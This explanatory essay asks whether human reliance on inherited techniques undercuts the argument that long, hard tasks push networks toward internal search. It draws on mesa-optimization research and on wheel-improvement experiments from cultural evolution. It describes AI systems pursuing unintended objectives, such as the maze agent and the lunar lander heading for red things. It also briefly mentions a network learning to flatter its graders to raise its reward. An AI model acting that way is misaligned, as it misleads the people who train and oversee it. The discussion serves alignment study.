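# Does Inherited Human Know-How Show That Hard Tasks Can Be Done Without Internal Search?

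## Internal search and why long, hard tasks are thought to favour it

Internal search is a process inside a brain or a neural network that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them against some objective, and selects among them. A chess player searches internally by picturing several moves, imagining the reply to each, and playing the most promising one. A heuristic instead maps a situation to an action without comparing alternatives, as when a cook lifts the pan because the milk is rising.

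Some AI safety researchers argue that training on long, hard tasks favours networks that search internally. This worries them because a network that searches needs a standard for scoring its candidates, and the standard that emerges from training may not be the one the developers intended. One objection is that people do many hard things using techniques they learned from others and that nobody alive worked out. If people can do these things without much search of their own, perhaps networks trained on human work can too.

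Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a performer can carry out a technique without search, whether anyone can invent or improve a technique without search, and where the search took place if the performer did none. A performer may be able to carry out a technique without search even if no one could invent or improve it that way.

### Optimizers and bottle caps

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers pick a measure of performance and run an algorithm, usually gradient descent, that repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction improves the measure. The finished network follows whichever procedure happened to score well, rather than one the developers wrote.

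Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when the procedure a trained network follows would itself be a search. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights. They call it the *base optimizer* and call the measure it improves the *base objective*. If the trained network also qualifies, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below"), and the objective it uses to score candidates is its *mesa-objective*. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself when it runs a search algorithm, not to a smaller agent inside it.

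Their example of something that is not an optimizer is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm. A person searched through possible tools and found one that holds water. Image classifiers are similar. Training reduces their error rate, but they generally don't optimize anything themselves. The definition therefore concerns internal structure, and reliably producing a certain result is not enough to show that something is an optimizer.

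The safety worry arises because the two objectives can differ. Suppose developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and its behaviour in training will look the same either way. If it learned to search for routes to red things, then in a maze with blue doors and red furniture it will navigate competently to the furniture.

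### Why a task might favour a searcher

Some tasks do not favour internal search. Simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a network that searches. For harder tasks, Hubinger and colleagues treat optimization as a quantity measured in bits, each of which halves the space of remaining policies. They hypothesize that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can supply these bits during training by tuning heuristics, or the trained network can supply them at run time by working out a good action for each case.

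In 2019 developers spent far more computation on training most models than on running them, and the authors thought this generally favoured tuned heuristics. Board games were already an exception. The best programs for Go, chess and shogi combined a network with a hand-written tree search. The authors guessed that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

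Their explanation is that search copes well with variety, and they sketch a simple model of this. Imagine an environment with *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own distinct policy. The base optimizer has *P* bits to spend. It spends *f(x)* of them on producing a network that can apply *x* bits of search at run time, and it spends the rest on tuning heuristics, which it has to spread across all *N* situations. Each situation then gets

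(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits in total. Nothing divides the *x* by *N*, because the network searches only in the situation it actually meets.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and a network uses 400 of it to provide 10 bits of run-time search. With 10 situations, pure heuristics get 100 bits per situation, while the searcher gets 60 + 10 = 70. With 100 situations, heuristics get 10 bits per situation and the searcher gets 6 + 10 = 16. The two are equal at *N* = 40, and the searcher's lead grows as *N* increases beyond that.

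The authors call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The assumption most relevant to techniques is that every situation needs a *completely* distinct policy. If one good rule covers a thousand situations, training has to produce it only once, so dividing by *N* makes heuristics look much worse than they are.

A separate argument is that base optimizers tend to favour simpler networks, and a search procedure can compress a complicated policy into a very short description. For example, a general procedure for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn on the route through one long maze. A base optimizer that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve *any* maze, even though it was trained on only one.

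Hubinger and colleagues also argue that because people often act as optimizers, a network that predicts people may need machinery for reasoning about optimization, which it could then use to do its own optimizing. On this view, training on human work could push a network towards internal search rather than remove the need for it.

These claims are about what training favours, and none of them proves that a hard task requires internal search. The 2019 paper presents them as hypotheses about systems more advanced than any that existed then. It also lists pressures against internal search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and an incomplete search algorithm may be useless, so training might never reach a complete one. Programmers can build the search in by hand, which leaves the network less to gain by learning it. A penalty on running time should also push the base optimizer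 to work out heuristics in advance instead of leaving that work to the network. Some later restatements are less guarded. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists compression, varied environments and tasks that need planning as three pressures that make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. There were no actual examples of mesa-optimizers in 2019, but *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) presents a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban as one.

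### The compute reply

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, criticised the compression argument. "Short" in that argument means something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour, and this measure ignores how long the program takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is a very short program but too slow to be useful. Human programmers favour short programs because their time usually costs more than the computer's. Vendrov suspects that this habit makes search look like a more natural solution than it is.

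Deep learning poses a different problem, which is to find the weights that give the best approximate answer within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov's example is a network with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation used to generate and reject candidates is then unavailable for a better direct policy, and being shorter gives search little advantage if gradient descent barely favours short algorithms. Vendrov concludes that the result might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something else for which people have no good intuitions.

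Both sides accept that a pressure towards short descriptions favours search and a pressure towards fast running disfavours it, as Hubinger and colleagues had already said. They dispute how strongly real training exerts either one. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, holds that a compact policy ties down fewer weights and leaves the others free to vary, so it fills more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to land on it. Vendrov answered that gradient descent, in its usual form, finds weights that are small in overall magnitude, which is not the same as finding a short program. He added that engineers of the time could shrink a model like GPT-3 only about twofold before its performance collapsed, so most of the weights seemed to be doing something. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short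 descriptions may be nearly equivalent, which Vendrov said would be a crux for him if true. Bushnaq then sketched an argument that the fewer independent features a network has, and the smaller they are, the broader the region of good weights around it, and that a penalty on large weights should push training towards such networks. He thought this looked like a kind of complexity measure, though perhaps not Kolmogorov's, and he had not yet formalized the step about the penalty.

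Vendrov conceded several exceptions:

- The argument covers search only, and not every kind of optimization. Gradient descent might still favour control of the sort a thermostat performs, where the system compares the current state with a desired one and acts on the difference.
- Some domains have few regularities to exploit. In randomized mazes there are no shortcuts for heuristics to use, so search costs little or nothing extra, and a bias towards simplicity could decide the matter in its favour.
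- Evolution has to pass the design of a brain through a genome, and that bottleneck *does* reward short descriptions. Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, with evolution as the base optimizer, but gradient descent in 2022 had no such bottleneck.

Vendrov added another after reading Wentworth, who had pointed out that there are general methods for producing heuristics. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version, and use that solution to guide work on the full problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls makes straight-line distance to the exit a rough guide to which way to go. Such methods reduce the computation search needs without tying it to one task. Vendrov wrote that they had moved him substantially towards expecting learned search, though he still thought the compression argument was wrong.

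*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this fixed allowance as the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can run without passing through something people can read, such as a word of written reasoning. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the limit is no more than 11,662 operations. If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are right, very shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a sequence of actions under uncertainty, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single pass. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure and finds that this depth has grown only slowly, and that no openly released reasoning model exceeds 17,000. Developers have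 increased serial computation mostly by having models write out more reasoning. Designs that loop through the same layers repeatedly, or that reason in hidden states instead of words, would loosen the limit.

A cap on *serial* steps doesn't rule out search inside one pass, though, since a network can do much of its work in parallel. For *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), researchers trained small networks to name the next step on a path through a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. The networks that learned the task tracked, for every point at once, which other points lay within a certain number of steps. This is a real search procedure, and it suits the hardware. The researchers also found that search was hard to learn, and concluded that standard training would not be enough to teach it to future models either.

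A model can write down a plan, find a fault in it and try another. This is external search, which means trying out candidates in the world, on paper or in written reasoning. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theoretical account of networks learning depth-first search as a trace of written steps. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end and backs up at dead ends. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent picks at random among unvisited branches and backs up only from a wrong endpoint or an exhausted branch. Each step follows a fixed rule without weighing alternatives, but the whole run is still a search.

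### Two meanings of "search"

Part of the disagreement under Vendrov's post was about what "search" means. Vendrov means a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Wentworth means any general procedure that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that does well on it. Evaluating candidates one by one is only one way to do this, and usually a bad one.

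Whether human planning counts as search depends on which of the two definitions is used. Wentworth describes someone planning a trip to the grocery store. Stores are everywhere but her calendar is tight, so she looks for a free slot before choosing a store. Frozen food has to go straight home, so she looks for a slot near the end of the day, then picks a store based on where she will be just beforehand. She gets from a goal to a plan by working through constraints and smaller problems, without listing and scoring complete plans. She could plan a holiday or a dinner party the same way, so Wentworth considers this a central case of search. Vendrov called the same sort of thinking "not very search-like", because human problem solvers evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities where a standard search algorithm evaluates millions.

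Each definition has awkward cases. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves a set of equations directly, without ever considering a wrong answer, and Vendrov finds it strange to call that a search. One critic complained that Wentworth's definition counts every way of solving a problem as search, including lookup tables. Wentworth replied that a method must be general to count, which excludes methods that solve only a small number of problems.

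A middle position seems more useful than either. It requires candidates, an evaluation and a selection, but allows the candidates to be *pieces* of plans. On this view, the grocery shopper does a little search when she compares one free slot with another. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI company Conjecture, allows for this, saying that in chess the things being considered may be threats instead of moves, and that a researcher who looks inside a network only for complete candidate solutions could miss the search entirely.

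The same post suggests asking where the narrowing-down came from. Strong chess players remember real positions far better than novices do, because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units, and the advantage vanishes when someone scatters the pieces at random. A master who weighs four moves has in effect thrown out thirty others without looking at them. Whatever taught her to do that did most of the optimizing, and she may have done only the last small part on the spot. This matters for inherited techniques, where the share left to the performer could shrink to almost nothing. (Vendrov himself credited accumulated culture, more than individual search, for human success.)

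### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares (2023), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* from the length of tasks instead of the economics of training. He was answering people who had noticed that the language models of the time did not seem to want anything. Those models were also poor at long undertakings, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and Soares claimed that the two observations were more or less the same fact. He reasoned that the world is large and plans keep meeting obstacles, so a system that switches to a new target at each obstacle won't reliably reach the original one. A system that succeeds at long tasks will therefore keep returning to some target despite the obstacles, which is all that Soares means by wanting "in the behaviorist sense". He wrote that to imagine the success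 without the wanting is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". He added that the target need not be the one the developers trained for.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that this overstated the connection. A system may be very good at answering the question "which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X in any sense that matters for risk. It would be just as helpful if asked about Y. Whoever writes the question chooses the target, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people *not* being able to control what a system wants. Christiano also thought that models were already managing longer and longer tasks, and that people who had expected this ability to bring wanting with it should count that as evidence against their view. He did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but he attributed this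 to training for high reward across many contexts rather than to the length of tasks in particular. Such training could produce a system that wants reward or something that goes with it.

Soares argued that long tasks need a reasoner on the spot because nobody can write out a full research plan in advance. The plan would have to branch on every possible result of every experiment. A reasoner is a compressed version of that plan, so this is the compression argument on a larger scale. The obvious reply, raised in the same discussion, is to ask a model for a good next action at each step. A simple program that did this every hour would steer around obstacles for months. The combined system would want things in Soares's sense, whether the model compared plans or applied heuristics.

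The behavioural claim can be entirely right and still leave the mechanism open. Soares acknowledges this and makes no claim about internal states. But he also finds it "a little hard to imagine" that a skilled long-term planner contains no reasonably strong optimization, which is a claim about internals that behaviour alone cannot establish. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, illustrates the difficulty. A thermostat shows a simple form of "wantlike" behaviour by holding a house between two temperatures in all sorts of weather, yet it predicts nothing and compares nothing. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre kept moving a digger wasp's cricket away from her burrow while she was inside checking it. Each time, some forty in all, she dragged the cricket back and went in to check again. In another colony of the same species, a wasp changed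 her routine after two or three rounds. She may have learned from experience, or she may have had one more rule, about skipping a step when a routine stalls. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody can tell which by examining her neurons.

People who expect hard tasks to favour internal search still think it eventually does better because it carries over to new cases. A driver who has memorized the turns for one trip is lost on any other, while a driver who has learned the street map can plan new routes. This is a fair reason to expect more search where tasks keep changing, and it suggests that unfamiliar trips are a better test than familiar ones. Even if such a test showed that the second driver must have a map, it would not show how she uses it to pick a route.

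## The objection from inherited culture and the replies to it

Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer because, according to Hubinger and colleagues, their brains run goal-directed optimization as well as heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Most other organisms, such as plants, only carry out the heuristics. Goal-directed optimization lets people do things with no precedent in evolution, such as building computers. People also show that a mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, which in this case is passing on genes, since some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", and they don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

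The computer is an awkward example, though. The genome doesn't describe one, but nobody who builds a computer today starts with only what the genome provides. An engineer inherits arithmetic, logic, metallurgy and the designs of earlier machines, and could have worked out only a small part of this alone. If genes didn't supply the technique, it might have come from one brain, but it might also have come from thousands of people over several centuries.

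### Two accounts of human success

Anthropologists and psychologists were arguing about this long before it was connected to AI. In 1987 John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they survive by reasoning about cause and effect. The psychologist Steven Pinker later developed the idea. A hunter can devise a new trap within days, but her prey can evolve new defences only over many generations.

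Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, argue instead that humans occupy a "cultural niche". People may well be cleverer than other animals, they say, but nobody is clever enough to work out alone everything needed to live in even one habitat. People learn most of it from others, and the stock of knowledge improves as it is passed down. Pinker also gives language and cooperation a large part, and the cultural account still needs a source of improvements. The two sides disagree about how much individual reasoning contributes.

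Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, take the cultural side and criticise what they call "Great Brain" theories of innovation. They quote Pinker's 1997 account of invention: "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". They respond that several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the main ingredients were already in circulation. They also cite work by Winkler and colleagues on American patents and census records from 1880 to 1940. People with the same surname took out more patents when they lived in counties with a wider mix of surnames, a proxy for a wider mix of backgrounds. Henrich and Muthukrishna also hold that the 56 billion neurons human ancestors gained over about two million years were for learning from others and passing things on, rather than for solving problems alone.

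This is good evidence that inventiveness depends on contact with other people, but much weaker evidence about how inventors think. Someone with access to more ingredients might search through more combinations or might find more of them by luck, and patent counts would rise either way. Henrich and Muthukrishna allow for both, saying that new ideas may come through serendipity, insight or a mix of the two.

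### The 2022 exchange

The cultural account came into the dispute about learned search through the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. One commenter thought Vendrov overestimated how much the genome matters as a bottleneck. The commenter said that searching for ways to meet an objective seemed central to what humans can do, and that anyone who disagreed should describe an algorithm that does no search and is anywhere near as capable as a person.

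Vendrov disagreed that search is what sets humans apart from other species. He wrote that people succeed because language and mimicry let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale, not because individuals are especially good at thinking, optimizing or searching. He wasn't sure what this implied for AI, and he admitted that he had said little about alternatives to search beyond pointing vaguely at hierarchical control, in which higher levels set targets and lower levels correct deviations from them. His best example of a capable system without search was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. He considered it superhuman and thought it very unlikely to be weighing many possibilities before each action.

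The critic replied that culture and search both matter. The critic thought a bundle of heuristics can't build a printing press or a steam engine unless long evolutionary trial and error has first supplied those heuristics. Yet humans built steam engines without generations of selection for skill at building them.

This rules out genetic evolution as the source of the steam engine, but not culture, because each generation of engines built on earlier ones. James Watt started from Thomas Newcomen's design, which was already about fifty years old, and added a separate condenser so that the main cylinder no longer had to cool down at every stroke. Both sides could cite Watt as support, since he inherited nearly the whole machine but seems to have reasoned his way to the change.

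They ended by suspecting that they had meant different things by "search". Vendrov then restated his own meaning, which was that a system searches if it "behaves (especially off the training distribution) as if" it were going through solutions, where "off the training distribution" means in situations unlike those it trained on. This is quite a large shift, from what happens inside a system to how it behaves. On this definition, someone who follows an inherited recipe perfectly might or might not count as a searcher, and we couldn't tell which by watching her follow it. To find out, we would have to take away an ingredient and see what she did.

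### The objection, step by step

Vendrov used culture to play down search in humans and left the implications for AI open. Spelled out as an argument about networks, the objection runs:

1. People perform hard tasks with techniques that they did not work out.
2. Performing such a technique need not involve search over plans.
3. Networks trained on human work are in a similar position, because they pick up techniques that people have already worked out.
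4. So the difficulty and length of a task do not, by themselves, show that a network that can do it searches internally.

It is easy to read more into that last line than it contains. Three different claims are in play:

- A network *could* do hard, long tasks without internal search.
- Training is *likely* to produce a network of this kind.
- A network of this kind could *keep up with a searcher on new tasks*.

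The premises support only the claim about what is possible. That is enough to challenge Soares, but it is a much weaker challenge to Hubinger and colleagues, who argued only that certain conditions favour a searcher. Showing that training is likely to produce a non-searcher would require a further argument, something like Vendrov's about limited computation. Examples of people using old techniques on old tasks, however many there are, cannot show that a non-searcher would keep up on new ones.

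### How well the premises hold up

The safest of the three claims is that people use techniques they did not work out themselves. *The elephant in the room*, an article on the psychology of what researchers call "cumulative technological culture", describes it as the gradual build-up of techniques and tools too complex for a single individual to invent. The article reports that researchers have attributed this build-up to imitation (copying faithfully) and innovation (improving what one has copied).

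But people inherit more than recipes. Henrich and Muthukrishna also include "thinking tools" such as counting systems and fractions, and standards for what counts as a good reason or as evidence. Some of these tools are search procedures. A child who learns long division learns to guess a digit, multiply, and try a smaller digit if the result is too big. She didn't invent the method, but she runs a small search every time she uses it. Someone whose parents taught her to list her options and compare them has also inherited a method of internal search. So showing that a technique is inherited doesn't show that its user isn't searching, and the objection needs cases where the inherited technique doesn't involve search.

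Whether people can use a technique without searching over plans depends on how closely their situation matches the one the technique was for. Baking a familiar loaf in a familiar oven probably takes no comparison of plans. By contrast, Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* opens with a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and write moderation policies for a website. He had done most of these tasks only once, and he did a decent job. There can hardly have been a ready-made technique for each.

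People may still have inherited ready-made pieces of a solution. Wentworth describes two ways old solutions help with new problems. People can store the answers to recurring subproblems, and they can reuse heuristics, which tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, the habit of finding a free time slot first works just as well for meetings and trips to the cinema as for grocery shopping. With enough such pieces, very little may remain to be decided. Wentworth would still call assembling them search, though Vendrov might not. On either view, the objection is much more convincing for one familiar technique than for choosing among a hundred techniques and fitting them together.

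It isn't settled whether inherited technique replaces thinking, as the objection assumes. A 2017 commentary, *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, describes a paradox. One hypothesis is that learning from others encouraged the evolution of general intelligence, but researchers often suggest that social learning reduces people's reliance on their own thinking and exploration. The commentary calls for a clearer account of which contexts have which effect.

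Suppose inherited know-how mostly does show that hard tasks can be done without internal search. Some critics of the 2019 definition even doubt that it fits people at all, since a brain usually weighs three or four alternatives at most and leaves the rest to heuristics. One reply compares three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol never thinks about it, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on a way out. His personality is much like Carol's, but he poses the same kind of security problem as Alice. Five barriers that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty if they fail independently, but Bob will look for a way to make all five fail at once. Similarly, the 4% of human activity that involves search may be what matters, even if the other 96% involves none.

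The claim that networks trained on human work are in a similar position is partly true by construction, at least for a network trained only to imitate what people wrote. But human work contains records of people searching as well as the techniques they ended up with. A mathematician's notebook, for example, includes failed attempts. A network that learns to continue such a notebook could also learn to search, and Hubinger and colleagues expected that predicting people might require some machinery of this kind. The claim also doesn't apply to networks that learn from reward alone, which have no human technique to inherit, and it covers only part of the training when developers first train a model on human text and then reward it for solving problems.

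### Why length still counts for something

Even if we grant every premise, the conclusion depends heavily on the words "by themselves". Length can be evidence of search without proving it, and a little arithmetic gives an idea of how strong that evidence is.

Suppose each step of a task carries an independent 1% chance of meeting a situation that no inherited technique covers. The chance of getting through *n* steps without meeting one is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500. If a more thorough stock of techniques cuts the risk to 0.1% per step, the chance of getting through 500 steps rises to about 61%.

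Real tasks are less tidy, and their obstacles tend to come in clusters. But the calculation does show that the two sides should be arguing about how much of the task the inherited stock covers. If a performer has a small stock, success on a long task is strong evidence that something dealt with the gaps in it. The evidence is weaker if the performer has absorbed a large share of everything people have written down, because there may have been few gaps. A performer can also deal with a gap without internal search. A person who gets stuck can ask a neighbour or try things by hand, and a model can run code and read the error message.

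### The search happened, but somewhere else

Defenders of search can accept most of this objection. They can reply that the performer may do no searching, but somebody must have searched or the technique would not exist. An inherited technique would then be like the bottle cap described by Hubinger and colleagues, for which the designer did all the searching.

Vendrov similarly wrote in his replies that he would not call an algorithm very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent through a billion-dimensional space and then acted, because whatever had set up its starting point and error signal would have done nearly all of the optimizing.

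The reply seems right about where techniques come from, provided that "search" can include processes that nobody carried out in their head. Ants find food as a colony by following one another's trails, although the individual ant may compare nothing. The same rules can trap them in a "death spiral", walking in a circle until they collapse. Human populations can also search by varying what they do and copying what seems to work, and they too can get stuck. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, and they largely vanished from American roads for a century.

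This reply is a substantial concession on the original question. The safety argument was about search inside the network, so it matters a great deal whether the search happens there or was already done by people in eighteenth-century Scotland.

One reason is the standard that the search uses to score its candidates. A search that finished long ago used the standards of whoever was doing it or, in blind copying, whatever made one variant spread faster than another. The resulting technique shows the effects of that standard but, unlike a mesa-optimizer, doesn't contain it and can't apply it to anything new. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, a network's behavior no longer depends on the base objective. If the network searches, the mesa-objective determines which plans it picks, including plans for situations that the developers never thought of.

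People can also test a fixed technique before they rely on it, and the technique will stay the same afterward, but a system that searches while it runs can produce a plan that didn't exist when it was tested.

Where the search happens also affects which remedies are available. Wentworth suggests aligning a trained network by "retargeting" it, which would mean finding its general-purpose search process and pointing that process at a goal people have chosen. If the search took place among the people who wrote the training data, the network may contain no such process. Researchers who look for its objective would find nothing and might wrongly feel reassured.

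Gradient descent is also a search, and it runs after the human one. It keeps whichever human techniques improve the base objective, for whatever reason. If flattering the person who grades the answers raises the score, a network can acquire flattery, an inherited technique that people have already tested thoroughly on one another.

### Landing in the wrong crater

A network without internal search can still go after the wrong thing, and do it well. Matthew Barnett, who has written on AI alignment, illustrated this with a simulated lunar lander. During training the landing pad is always red. What really makes a patch of ground a landing pad is the pair of flags on either side of it, but the network picks up on the colour. Its whole policy might come to three rules:

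- If the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If the red ground is to the right, swap those two settings.
- If the red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

The lander does not generate candidates or compare them. It does very well in training, but in a landscape with a blue pad and a red crater, it steers smoothly into the crater. The maze agent that went for red things failed in the same way, but the lander has no objective written down anywhere inside it, and an engineer who looked for one would find thruster settings instead.

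Barnett knew that a system with three rules would not be dangerous, but he argued that the same design could scale up. An outer loop recognises which kind of situation it is in and calls the matching routine, and the routines can be arbitrarily complicated, including "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris". A reader soon objected that finding the fastest route to Paris involves search. Barnett replied that the fault lies in the rule that called for Paris, not in the search, which finds a good route. Another critic thought this was just optimization with an objective that switches from case to case, and suspected, without being sure, that capabilities robust enough to be seriously dangerous would still need optimization.

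If the objection from culture succeeded completely, it would remove one reason to expect a network to contain an objective of its own, but the lander would still be in the crater. The objection's success would change what people should fear from such a system. The lander with three rules has no response if someone covers the crater with a grey sheet, whereas a lander that searched for ways to reach red ground might work out how to remove the sheet. Vendrov guessed that, at a given level of ability, systems that search are more likely to fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions, but he added that at the limit of ability either kind could be lethal.

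## Wheels and bows: technology made with partial understanding

The objection from culture depends on real cases in which people get good results from techniques they did not work out. Researchers have looked for such cases in laboratories and among people who make their own hunting weapons, though not to study search. They wanted to know whether people can improve a technology while having little *causal understanding*, the ability to predict how changing part of a system will change its performance. Supporters of the cultural niche expect that they can, while supporters of the cognitive niche expect improvement to depend on understanding.

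### The wheel in Lille

Maxime Derex and three colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2019. In a laboratory in Lille, France, they built a wheel with four spokes that rolled down about a metre of sloping rail. Each spoke carried a small weight that could be set in 12 positions, which made 20,736 (12⁴) wheels possible. The task was to find one that reached the bottom quickly.

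Some wheels never roll. For the rest, the moment of inertia and the position of the centre of mass determine the time. The moment of inertia measures how hard it is to set the wheel spinning, and it is low when the weights sit close to the axle. If the top and downhill weights sit further out than the other two, the wheel starts off heavier at the top and on the downhill side, and the falling weight gives it an early push. But moving a weight outwards to get this push also makes the wheel harder to spin.

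Students worked in chains of five. Each had five trials and saw the wheel's speed after every one. The next student then received the last two settings and their speeds. Everyone knew about this handover, and part of each student's pay depended on how well the next one did. Fourteen chains passed on only the settings and speeds, while in another fourteen each student also wrote the next one a short theory of what makes the wheel fast.

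After the five trials, each student took a test of understanding. For each of ten pairs of wheels, the student had to say which wheel would be faster or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in inertia and five in centre of mass.

The wheels got faster over the generations, but the students' understanding of them did not improve. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports that in the chains without theories, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, against a possible maximum of about 154. The average test score was 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. Guessing among the three answers would score 3.3, so the students knew a little about the wheel.

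Derex and colleagues describe the gain in speed as an optimization of 71%. That is not 145.7 as a share of 154, which would be about 95%. It is the share of the remaining gap that later generations closed:

(145.7 − 123.6) / (154 − 123.6) = 22.1 / 30.4 ≈ 73%

The rounded figures give 73% instead of 71%, probably because the maximum is only approximate. The calculation also starts from the first student's last trial, and by then she had reached about 80% of the maximum speed with nobody to copy.

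Inheriting a theory did not help students build faster wheels. Of the 56 students who received one, 15 got correct information about only inertia, 17 about only the centre of mass, 6 about both and 18 about neither. Students who read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. On the test, they did better than others on inertia and worse on the centre of mass, while students who read about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. Derex told Scientific American that they "get stuck with a partially correct solution."

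The theories probably had this effect by changing what students tried. Some students who inherited no theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and they showed the same lopsided knowledge. Overall understanding developed slightly better in the chains with theories, and their last generation finished a little ahead.

### Technical reasoning and the Lyon replication

When the Lille result appeared, François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud were writing an article that offered a rival account. They argued that cumulative technological culture depends heavily on *technical reasoning*, a largely wordless ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns to new situations. On this view, people who learn a technique from others partly rebuild it from their own understanding of how it works.

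If that is right, it weakens the objection from culture, because the learner would not receive a finished routine. Each learner would have to redo some of the work of producing the technique. That work might include internal search, if the learner tries several explanations and rejects the bad ones. It might also be quick recognition, as when someone sees at once that a sharp edge will cut.

*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of the Lyon researchers, explains what the group thought had gone wrong in Lille. "No difference" was never the right answer. A student who expected the three answers to come up equally often might choose it for about a third of the pairs and lose all those points. Even if she got every other pair right, she would score less than 7 out of 10, and any gain in understanding would look about a third smaller than it was.

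For *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues built their own wheel and collected data in early 2020. They wrote longer tests, with 24 items and no "no difference" option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. They reported that the wheel again got faster over the generations, but this time participants' understanding also improved. People who had worked with the wheel understood it better than the control group did, even when they had inherited nothing from earlier participants.

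This counts against treating the flat line in Lille as a general law. But it doesn't show that understanding produced the faster wheels. Someone near the end of a chain starts with good examples and may learn from them, so the understanding could be a by-product of success.

The Lyon group's account has other support. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a later experiment in which participants received only partial or degraded information from the person before them. Performance and understanding still rose, and the solutions became more alike over the generations. If participants had only copied, they should have passed on the flawed information. They evidently corrected it, though they could have done so by trial and error as well as by reasoning. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning*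 reviews research on tool use and concludes that copying someone else's actions with a tool itself requires causal understanding. A 2025 brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, found that brain regions linked to technical reasoning are active when people watch toolmaking. This fits the account but does not show that copying would fail without those regions.

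How much people can work out for themselves must depend on the object. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, had people make baskets and credited their success partly to an ability to predict causes and effects, which let beginners plan and build a basket. They add that someone who finds a discarded tool next to the remains of a meal may be able to infer how it was made and what it was for. Such inferences become less plausible as the workings of an object become harder to see. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, agree that people reason in complex ways, but say that Osiurak and Reynaud neglect the time and energy it would take to acquire skills without special abilities for learning from others.

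### The third wheel, in Gothenburg

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg. Six chains followed the Lille procedure with written theories. In six more, the experimenter twice asked each participant to explain their reasoning. In the last six, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their two most recent. The changes made no clear difference to the results.

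Wheels got faster along the chains, as they had in Lille and Lyon. The researchers measured understanding with the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, without the "no difference" option. They also measured it by grading each written theory from 0 to 4, with up to two points for inertia and two for the centre of mass.

The two measures gave different results. Theories improved over the first four generations, and participants who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. Scores on the pairs rose only slightly and showed no link with wheel speed. The data were about 26 times more likely if theory quality and speed were linked than if they weren't (a Bayes factor of about 26). For test scores and speed, the data were about 23 times more likely if there was no link. Participants who wrote good theories were also no more likely to do well on the pairs.

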